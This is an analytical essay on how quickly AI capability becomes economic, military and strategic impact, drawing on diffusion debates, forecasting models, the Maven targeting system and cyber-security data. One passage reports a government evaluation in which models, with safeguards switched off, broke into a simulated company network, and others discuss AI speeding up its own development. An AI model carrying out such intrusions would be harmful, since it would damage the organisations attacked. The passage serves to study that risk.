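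Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes do serious harm. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this mainly to safety concerns, since complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. For example, a tool from the medical software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests on old records it was partly predicting cases that doctors had already spotted. The age of the methods is weaker evidence of a delay, because people may also keep using simple methods where complex ones predict hardly any better.

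Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance quickly. They clarified this in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, after some readers thought their argument depended on AI progress stalling. They added that earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts of most work, and that regulation or poor coordination often slows the rest. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

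In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still expect people and organisations to set the pace.

Parts of this position are almost impossible to refute, and by the newsletter's own account, many readers find it close to a tautology. Everyone agrees that products take some time to spread. The testable claim is that the large effects will take decades.

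### The case that AI is not yet good enough

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel called talk of slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities", meaning a comforting excuse for what AI can't yet do. He argued that skilled immigrants start doing useful work soon after they arrive, without employers having to rebuild the office around them, and that an AI with the same abilities should be even easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and pick up what the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, but a firm could run another copy of an AI that had already done the job well.

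Patel also argued that firms would pay trillions of dollars for AI that could do office workers' jobs, since those workers earn tens of trillions a year worldwide. By Patel's rough estimate, AI companies were earning about 10,000 times less than they would if AI could do those jobs.

Patel thought AI lacked the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have some other small task tomorrow. A person learns each task from a few corrections, while a company would have to build a separate training process for the AI every time.

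The comparison with immigrants works best for office jobs that need no licence. Even a highly skilled surgeon who moves abroad normally has to qualify again before operating. Employers also take on newcomers a few at a time. A firm that added 10,000 AI workers in a month would have to find work for them all and decide who is responsible for their mistakes.

New firms could avoid some of these problems by organising themselves around AI from the start. Second Thoughts suggests that nimble start-ups, or companies that ignore rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, could take business from cautious rivals. New firms also have no old systems to connect. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, AI raised output far more in new code than in old.

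How quickly newcomers could displace older firms depends on the size of their advantage. An older firm can carry on, as the owners of steam-powered factories did, as long as its running costs stay below a newcomer's full cost. If very capable AI pushed the newcomer's full cost below the older firm's running costs, the older firm would have to convert or close, at least in markets that newcomers are free to enter.

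*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that electricity is the wrong comparison, because smartphones, search engines and social media spread within years and no earlier technology imitated thought. On this view, slow adoption is evidence about institutions more than about AI. But the essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

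### What Patel changed his mind about

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel expects AI research to advance similarly because, like mathematics, it gives clear feedback, such as whether a new training method produces a better model. AI that is good at research could then work out how AI can learn on the job.

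In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published 11 days later, Patel still attributed slow uptake to AI's poor learning, which he argued makes it less productive. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor".

Narayanan describes today's AI in much the same way. In an interview quoted in Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he said that AI will do any task people can specify precisely, leaving people the work nobody can specify in advance. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

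Both sides therefore think AI is weak at messy, unspecified work. Patel expects AI to learn to do it within a few years. Narayanan thinks people will be unwilling to give it to AI, because nobody can foresee what might go wrong.

### Which obstacles would better AI remove?

If Patel is right about 2030, the length of the remaining delay depends on which obstacles are still there when the AI arrives.

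| Obstacle | Effect of more capable AI | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Mostly removes it | Firms give AI access to their systems |
| Training staff | Mostly removes it | Managers redesign the work |
| Data access | Removes part of it | Owners agree to share their data |
| Verification | Removes it where mistakes are cheap | Somebody builds reliable checks |
| Liability | Leaves it | Courts and insurers settle who pays |
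| Regulation | Leaves it or adds to it | Legislators and regulators change the rules |
| Trust | Reduces it slowly | AI builds up a record of safe use |
| Physical equipment | Makes shortages worse at first | Companies build chips, power plants and robots |
| Incumbents' interests | Weakens them in open markets | Governments let newcomers compete |

Better AI has already removed obstacles to integration in programming. Anand S (2026), in *How AI bottlenecks shift*, recalls that AI at first couldn't write useful code, then didn't know the company's existing code, and then couldn't finish a fix by itself. Once it could do all three, the problem became reviewing its work. In other fields, AI companies still send people to adapt their products to the customer. OpenAI's engineers, for example, have worked with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on advice about pesticides. A more capable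 AI could presumably do much of that work itself.

The need to train users is a similar case. About a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users chose them on a given day, according to O'Reilly. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as evidence that diffusion lags behind capability. But GPT-5 then began choosing the right kind of model automatically, and that one change ended much of the delay. Use of reasoning rose dramatically without users having to learn anything.

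Lack of data is a harder obstacle to remove, because much of what an organisation knows is not in its files. An AI that learned on the job could pick up unwritten knowledge as new employees do, but only if the organisation let it take part in the work. Privacy rules or reluctance to share information with an AI company might prevent that, however well the AI learned.

### Checking the work and answering for it

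Frey argues that AI has created an obstacle that computers mostly avoided. AI can make up arithmetic or sources, which spreadsheets and search engines don't do. Its mistakes can be convincing, and finding them takes the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this the "verification tax". In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with invented citations, which its own review had missed and the opposing lawyers found.

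Whether better AI removes this tax depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a check costs C and always finds the mistake, an unnoticed mistake costs L, and the chance of one is p. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L > C

If a check costs $500 and a mistake costs $50,000, a firm should check AI's work as long as AI makes a mistake in more than 1% of cases. If the error rate fell from 10% to 0.5%, the firm could stop checking. If a mistake costs $5 million, the firm should keep checking until AI makes a mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. Better AI makes mistakes less often, but it also encourages firms to give AI larger jobs, where each mistake can cost more. Frey points out that an agent that moves money or deletes a database can do far more damage than a chatbot that gets a paragraph wrong.

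Making AI's output easier to check also helps. Frey cites a large study in which an AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14% more productive, partly because the tasks were standard and the answers easy to judge. AI can do some of the checking itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even unreliable AI is very helpful for finding errors. Frey worries that, in the longer term, firms will hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and so run short of people who know enough to check AI's work.

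Liability remains an obstacle even when AI outperforms people. *Microsoft's AI diagnostic panel crosses a medical threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Microsoft diagnostic system solved 83% of complex simulated medical cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors. A doctor who followed its advice with a real patient could still face a malpractice claim. If such results hold up in hospitals, the legal risk might eventually shift to doctors who don't consult AI. Courts would have to decide that case by case.

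People need a record of safe use before they trust a system, and building one takes time. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, somebody has to observe about 30,000 cases without a failure. A hospital with ten suitable patients a day would need more than eight years, while an online service with a million users a day would need less than an hour. Part of the record also stops applying when a new model replaces the old one, so rapid progress can make trust harder to earn. Even a good record may not be enough, since Kapoor and colleagues note that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

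### Rules, equipment and rivals

Better AI may bring more regulation. In 2010 automated trading probably contributed to a sudden stock-market crash, and regulators responded with automatic halts to trading. In medicine, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask how far trials could be shortened, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations. A regulator could accept shorter trials within a year or refuse them for decades, and the decision would depend only partly on AI's capability.

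Physical equipment is a different kind of limit, because more useful AI increases the demand for it. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht gives the example of an agent that needs four times the computing power because it can work twice as long and people use it twice as much. Leicht assumes that prices fall only about threefold a year. The cost of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster, but firms doing important work will usually want the best model, where the savings are smaller.

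Patel argues that robot hardware is already good enough, because a person can learn to operate a robot remotely and do useful work with very little training. Robots still lack software that learns as quickly as that person. Even with such software, companies would have to manufacture and install the robots in large numbers.

Established firms and professions can use the law to keep newcomers out. Some places ban AI from giving legal advice, and better AI would give lawyers more reason to defend those bans. Where there is no such protection, better AI would help newcomers undercut established providers.

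### Does faster progress provoke more resistance?

Leicht argues that these obstacles grow when AI advances faster, which would slow it down again, much as a body cools itself when it gets too hot. Serving millions of new customers turns an inventive laboratory into a large, slow company. It also takes up chips that researchers need, and companies largely decide the supply of chips years in advance. Finally, people who see AI taking over their work will demand that politicians stop it. Leicht contrasts weaving, where machines arrived suddenly and workers revolted, with farming, where change was slow enough for people to move to cities and find other jobs. (The two trades differed in other ways too, so speed may not be the whole explanation.)

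In November 2026 American voters opposed data centres in ballot votes, so some of them are willing to block part of the AI industry's expansion. These votes support Leicht's claim that rapid expansion meets resistance. They could also directly limit the supply of computing power, though companies can try to build elsewhere if they spend more time and money. The votes are weaker evidence of fear of AI itself, because people may object to a data centre for the same reasons they would object to a large factory next door. To test Leicht's idea properly, researchers would have to check whether resistance rises after AI advances quickly or takes over jobs.

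Governments may also override local objections if they believe they are in a race with a rival country. Leicht doubts this, because politicians who ignored job losses would give their opponents an easy issue to campaign on. Leicht finds it more plausible that AI will help ease the bottlenecks, for example by improving chip manufacturing, but has seen little convincing work on how soon that could happen.

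If Leicht is right, a forecaster can't add a fixed number of years for diffusion, because the delay would depend on how fast AI advances.

### "Not yet adopted" or "not yet capable"?

Low use of AI could mean that employers are slow to adopt it or that it can't yet do the work. Telling the two apart would require studying an employer that wants to use AI, can afford it, needs nobody's permission and gives it the same access as a new employee. If AI did the whole job there for six months with no more supervision than a person needs, and similar employers still weren't using it, slow adoption would explain the missing gain. If AI failed, it would not yet be capable of the job.

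Two of the cases above come close to this test. ChatGPT's reasoning models already worked when hardly anyone chose them, and use jumped once ChatGPT began selecting them automatically, so the obstacle was adoption. Patel is enthusiastic about AI and needs no licence to have it edit videos, but it still can't do the job, so what's missing in that case is capability.

Software engineering is harder to classify. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI has not caused mass layoffs there, although the profession has very few regulatory barriers. They conclude that most other professions are even better protected. But they also found that the real bottlenecks were deciding what to build, verifying and answering for the result, and understanding the code and the business deeply enough to do both (Willison). These are largely abilities that AI could acquire,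 apart from answering for the result, so the lack of layoffs is poor evidence of what would happen if it did.

Another way to separate the two explanations is to check whether firms get more out of the same AI model over time. If they do, they are still learning to use it, and part of the gain is delayed. The model's capability was the limit if output rises only when a better one arrives. So far, studies of software developers have produced conflicting results on whether output jumps after a major model launch. A large company could test this by keeping a few randomly chosen teams on an older model for a year and measuring how much their output rose.

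## Does strategic and military impact have to wait for wide adoption?

In the early 1990s, output per person in Japan reached about 85% of the American level, and Japanese companies led the world in several advanced industries, including consumer electronics. Yet Japan never overtook the United States, as it should have under the theory, held by many scholars of international politics, that the country that dominates the newest industries becomes the leading economic power.

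In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes this to how widely the two countries used computers. He argues that spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through the whole economy matters much more to a country's rise than inventing it. Japan made excellent electronics, but computers spread faster and further through American firms, which contributed to the productivity surge of the late 1990s. Ding gives much of the credit to education, because computer science degrees produced a broad supply of engineers who could use computers in other industries.

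The reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mostly find the history persuasive. David Kang objects that Japan had too few people ever to match the United States, and that it then avoided the economic reforms it needed. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan was a serious challenger by a measure that combines the two. But with about half of America's population, Japan would have needed twice America's output per person to have an economy as large. The comparison between Japan and the United States is therefore better evidence about productivity than about which country ends up most powerful.

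If Ding is right, AI will shift the balance between great powers only after it has spread through their economies, which could take decades. Ding expects the United States to do better than China at spreading AI through its economy because AI skills are more widespread in the United States. Drezner doubts that governments can make much use of the theory, since they can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight and few politicians plan decades ahead. Two other reviewers, Wei and Solingen, ask whether AI could drive its own spread by replacing workers. If it could replace the engineers who install it, a country would depend less on the broad supply of skills that Ding considers decisive.

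### Why the inventor of the aircraft carrier fell behind

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at battleship warfare, so it first planned to use the carrier's planes as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies instead used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) uses this example to introduce "adoption capacity theory", in which two requirements determine how quickly a military innovation spreads and who gains from it. The first is money. The amount needed depends on the price of the equipment and on whether militaries can buy the underlying technology commercially. The second is organisational change, which is hardest when an innovation alters what a military sees as its main task or threatens an elite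 group such as fighter pilots.

According to Horowitz, if military AI closely resembles commercial AI, many countries will be able to copy it, and the first to use it will not stay ahead for long. If it depends on secret research or very expensive computing, he argues, the richest militaries will gain the most. In either case, a military that has the technology can still lose its advantage by failing to reorganise, as the British navy did.

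### Maven, from 2017 to the war with Iran

The American military's best-known AI system, Maven, took about nine years to reach large-scale use. The Pentagon set it up in 2017 to recognise objects in images and video, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how an Army corps and several technology companies then developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. The software, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders select targets.

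In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, because the weapons and the enemy also differed.

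Adoption of Maven accelerated once the war began, so an urgent need can evidently shorten a delay that looked permanent in peacetime. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

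Money was not the main obstacle, although secure computing is expensive. The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, so it is asking Congress to fund data centres of its own (Harper). Several other obstacles were organisational. The Pentagon has repeatedly restructured the offices in charge of AI since 2018 (GAO). The office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). NATO began using Maven in 2026. The colonel in charge told Forces News that NATO's generals and admirals support the system, but many officers of his own rank would rather keep using PowerPoint (*Melting the frozen middle*).

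In January 2026 the Pentagon created a board to waive its own rules on testing, contracts and hiring, and ordered its staff to adopt new AI models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry welcome the board but think the 30-day deadline could backfire, because people who do not know how a model fails may trust it too much or stop using it. Horowitz, who worked on new technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, is more worried about delay. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he said the Pentagon "has been slow to scale" uses of AI that already work. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its most important AI projects.

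Faster targeting also did not change other parts of the war effort. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, a third of the first day's total. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book's claim that Maven has since raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day, nearly 15 times that average. The pace of strikes may have dropped after the first day partly because fewer targets were left. But the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, also questioned whether its supply chains could support such a campaign for months or years (Harper). The number of targets struck measures activity, like a count of pull requests, and is weak evidence of whether a war achieves its purpose.

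Maven supports Horowitz's view that organisations determine how fast a military benefits from a technology. It less strongly supports the idea that the benefit has to wait for wide adoption. When the war began, Maven's users made up about 2% of the nearly three million people who work for the Pentagon, and they were enough to change how the campaign was fought.

### Breaking one link

Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms. AI has to improve nearly all of an economy's essential tasks to make it much more productive, but somebody may need to disable only one to damage it. Jones's examples are a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Future Economist, a newsletter that reported on one of Jones's lectures, concludes that harms can come from AI's first, limited uses while most of the benefits are still years away.

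Under the weak-link formula, losing software could lower national output far more than adding software would raise it. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by only 0.9%, but losing half of the country's software would lower it by 3.3%, and losing 90% would cut output roughly in half.

Few attacks could do anything like that. Most affect one organisation and last for days or weeks, and people can often work around them or catch up afterwards. The formula implies that even losing 90% of the whole country's software for a day would reduce the year's output by about 0.14%. Jones's argument is strongest where the damage lasts or spreads by itself, as it could after an accident or attack at a virology laboratory.

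An attack is also a chain of tasks. A thief who breaks into a company's network still has to avoid notice, find something valuable and turn it into money. If AI speeds up only the break-in, the other steps limit how fast the thief can work, just as code review limits how fast a software company can work. How soon AI causes serious harm therefore depends partly on how much of the attacker's work it can do.

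### What has happened in cyber security

AI's ability to attack computer networks improved quickly in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. In April a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. In December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network without help in every completed run. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Real companies may be harder to attack, but the test suggests that AI can now carry out a long series of technical steps without a skilled person.

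Records of real attacks show a less dramatic change. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4% (Clubic, November 2026, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*), so the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from at most about 700 to about 1,400. The figures don't show how many of those attackers used AI, or how much damage they did, since each flaw counts once regardless of how many victims it has.

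Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws first, but someone still has to fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. When VulnCheck reviewed it, 217 were marked as fixed and 4,866 more had gone to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. Some of the reports were probably too recent to have been dealt with. But a maintainer also has to confirm each flaw, change the code and check that nothing else breaks, and many maintainers have no staff to help.

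After a developer fixes a security flaw, customers still have to install the new version. If 10,000 organisations use a program and 99% of them update it, 100 are still exposed, and an attacker who can easily test them all will find them. Protection depends on wide adoption much more than attack does. The difference is smaller for online services, where one company can protect every customer by repairing its own servers.

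So far the cyber evidence supports half of Jones's argument. A few users with a capable model can find flaws far faster than everybody else can repair them. But the share of flaws being exploited had not risen by November, and it probably would have if attackers had been quicker than defenders to take advantage of AI.

### When the maker is also the user

AI laboratories face few of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. They get their newest models first, understand them, and don't need to persuade a customer or connect to somebody else's old systems. If AI speeds up their research, they build better models, which can speed up the research again. This could have strategic consequences long before most firms use AI heavily, because the country with the leading laboratory could pull further ahead.

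Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had not yet found a significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and more investment in the organisation (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

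In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements could be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster. Suppose a laboratory's researchers used to raise its capability index by ten points a year. As the easy ideas run out, they add only six points a year, and AI adds the other four. AI now accounts for 40% of the gain, but the index rises no faster than before. Without AI, its growth would have slowed to six points a year. Similarly, more computing power at the oil company BP mostly made up for the growing difficulty of finding oil.

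Timing may also explain the difference. DeepMind's October findings cover work done by then, while Kavukcuoglu may have had the latest models in mind. A speed-up that began in the autumn would hardly show in an index that measures long-term progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have been generous about a product that Google sells. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, although an index the company designed itself is not ideal either.

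If the October finding is right, slow adoption probably doesn't explain the missing speed-up. DeepMind wants to use AI, can afford it and already relies on it for most of its code. The limit is more likely AI's ability to work without human direction, or the computing time that experiments need. Better models could remove the first limit quickly, but writing code faster would not by itself supply more chips.

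In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat AI's effect on AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that governments reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. Whether a laboratory has passed that threshold depends on how automation is measured. At DeepMind, AI was already writing more than half of the code, with no significant speed-up, while about 12% of the work needed no human contribution. A more useful measure would be how much a laboratory's models improve for a given amount of computing, compared with earlier years. Laboratories have the data to calculate this, but Sarma and colleagues expect competition to make them reluctant to share it.

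## How should a forecast get from capability to impact?

A laboratory can start using a new model the day training ends. Other organisations take longer, so a forecaster has to estimate how much of their work they will give to AI and how much they will gain from doing so. Economists have several methods for this, and each accounts for slow adoption in a different part of the calculation.

### Multiplying four numbers

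The simplest method comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize that year. It breaks AI's effect on productivity into four parts:

productivity gain = exposed task share × adoption × cost saving × labour share

The exposed task share is the share of the economy's work, by value, that AI could do or help with. Adoption is the share of that work for which firms use AI. The cost saving is how much AI lowers the labour cost of those tasks, and the labour share is labour's share of all costs.

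Suppose AI could help with 30% of tasks, firms use it for 40% of those, it saves 30% of the labour cost where it is used, and labour is 60% of all costs. Firms then use AI for 12% of tasks, and productivity rises by 2.2%. If adoption rises to 90% and nothing else changes, the gain is 4.9%. If adoption stays at 40% but better AI can help with 80% of tasks and saves 70% of the labour cost, the gain is 13.4%. Even at 100% adoption, the original AI would add only 5.4%.

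The 13.4% gain depends on firms adopting AI for the newly exposed tasks as readily as for the old ones. If they used it for only a tenth of the new tasks, the gain would be 7.1%. More capable AI can therefore lower average adoption for a while by exposing tasks that nobody has started using it for.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's estimate with two others that use similar formulas. One is by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The other is from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), an Anthropic paper by Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues.

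| Forecast | Exposed tasks | Adoption | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% in six years |
| The same, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% in six years |
| The same, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% in six years |

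Aghion and Bunel's forecast is ten times Acemoglu's. Different estimates of exposure account for a factor of 3, adoption for 2.2 and the cost saving for 1.5, so the two forecasts differ more about what AI can do than about how widely firms will use it. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* finds a similar difference between Acemoglu and Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic. Korinek thinks the difficulty of tasks rises gradually, with no sharp divide between easy and hard ones.

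Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision that estimated how much of the exposed work firms could profitably automate. The estimate is based on costs, and firms may take years to adopt profitable automation, so 23% could be too high. It could also be too low, because the estimate predates today's much cheaper models.

Forecasts usually take their estimate of cost savings from experiments. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials but 15% to 30% in field experiments. Someone who gets 30% more done per hour needs 23% less time for each task, so the field results imply time savings of 13% to 23%. More than 70% of the experiments covered simple, well-defined tasks, where gains may be easier to achieve, but they also used older tools than those of late 2026.

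### What Acemoglu expects now

Acemoglu still expects AI's effects to come slowly. In a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he predicts that within ten years AI will be able to fully take over less than 5% of work. One of his examples is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers got little from it over the next two decades because of company takeovers, poor compatibility and a product aimed at the wrong market.

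In October Acemoglu told Der Spiegel that no labour market would be left if AI came even close to superintelligence, and that this threat could arise within ten years, according to РИА Новости's *Нобелевский лауреат предрек уничтожение рынка труда из-за ИИ* (2026). This is compatible with the 5% figure if that figure applies only to a future in which AI stays well short of superintelligence.

A forecaster who thinks both futures are plausible should report them separately. For instance, an 80% chance of a 2% gain and a 20% chance of a 30% gain average to 7.6%, a gain that occurs in neither future.

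### Why the multiplication fails for large changes

Multiplying the four numbers gives the fall in costs, which is close to the rise in productivity only when both are small. If costs fall by 13.4%, the same resources produce 1/0.866 times as much, or 15.5% more. People also buy more of whatever has become cheaper, which raises the gain. How much more they buy depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

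| | Simple multiplication | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% exposed, 30% saving | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 80% exposed, 70% saving | 13.4% | 15.5% | 18% | 26% |

The choice of σ hardly matters for the smaller change, but it moves the answer by more than ten percentage points for the larger one. Whether the simple product is too high or too low depends on how the forecaster expresses the saving. On a logarithmic scale, the product is exact when σ is 1 and too high when σ is lower. Korinek's team uses logarithms, and the simple product for their extreme scenario is 14.4%, slightly above the 13.4% they published.

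The formula leaves out new products, investment, AI that speeds up research, and workers who lose their jobs and spend months looking for others. No value of σ corrects for these omissions. In the extreme scenario, national output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, more than twice the productivity gain, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Much of the difference presumably comes from businesses buying more equipment when it becomes more profitable. Unemployment in that scenario reaches nearly 12%.

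### Models, scenarios and surveys

A growth model lets these effects build on each other. In GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, more computing power and better algorithms increase the share of tasks that AI can do. This raises output, and investors put part of the extra output into more computing power. The delay comes mainly from adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to build up equipment quickly. Such costs represent the construction of data centres reasonably well, but they poorly represent a hospital that has the equipment and hasn't changed its routines. Jones and Tonetti's simulations instead represent all the delay with one number, the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, which is based on the past.

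Scenarios make the delay between capability and use an explicit assumption. Korinek and his co-authors assume that by 2030 firms will use AI for 20%, 40% or 60% of the work it could do. Nobody measured those figures, and the three scenarios have no probabilities attached. The scenarios are useful because a reader who thinks 40% is too high can change it and see how the results change. But AI is also more capable in the scenarios where firms use it more, so comparing two scenarios does not show how much of the extra output comes from faster adoption.

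Each answer in an expert survey usually includes an unstated assumption about the delay between capability and impact. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy. The typical person in all five groups expected AI to advance substantially by 2030. The experts disagreed about the economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they expected AI to progress at different rates. Better forecasts of capability would therefore leave most of that disagreement in place.

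Another survey asked AI researchers about capability and full automation separately. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Taken literally, this is an adoption lag of 69 years. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the median date for full automation had been 2164 a year earlier, and that rewording the question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Researchers evidently expect a long delay, but their estimates of its length are unstable.

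### What a two-year lag does

METR measures AI's progress by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If an organisation always uses models from some time ago, then

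frontier horizon / organisation's horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

The length of task that the best models can do doubles 6.7 times in two years, so an organisation two years behind uses systems about 100 times weaker on this measure. METR found that the best public models can now do 27-hour tasks, so the organisation's models would manage tasks of about 16 minutes. A year later, the figures would be about 270 hours and 2 hours 40 minutes. The organisation would be progressing as fast as the frontier, with both improving tenfold, but the gap in hours would be much wider.

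(The true gap in late 2026 is probably smaller than 100, because progress used to be slower. METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025, and 27 hours is 27 times that, after 20 months.)

The organisation progresses at the same rate as frontier AI unless its lag changes. If it falls a further three months behind each year, it gets only nine months of AI progress in twelve, and its horizon grows about 5.7-fold a year instead of tenfold. If it is two years behind and replaces its old system with the newest model, it gets two years of progress at once. A survey that finds an organisation two years behind measures only the length of the lag, so a forecaster also needs to know whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

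### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are largely software tasks with answers that a computer or a person can check. They do not include lifting patients, calming an angry customer or working out what a vague request means. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the AI takes, what it costs, or how much time people spend checking the result, so a system with a horizon a hundred times longer is not a hundred times more useful.

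The need for reliability can greatly delay when customers start using AI. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of a task, however long the task is. If it completes 27-hour tasks half the time, it completes 8.7-hour tasks 80% of the time, but it is 99% reliable only on tasks of about 23 minutes. At METR's pace, the 99% horizon would take another 22 months to reach 27 hours. A customer who needs that reliability would therefore start using AI for 27-hour tasks almost two years after the 50% horizon reached that length, even with no delay in adoption. Real failures are probably less regular than this, and checking can catch some of them, but a forecaster who attributes the whole two years to slow adoption would overlook the effect of reliability.

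### How good have the forecasts been?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that the public and people with excellent records of predicting world events were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, by a small margin.

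| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
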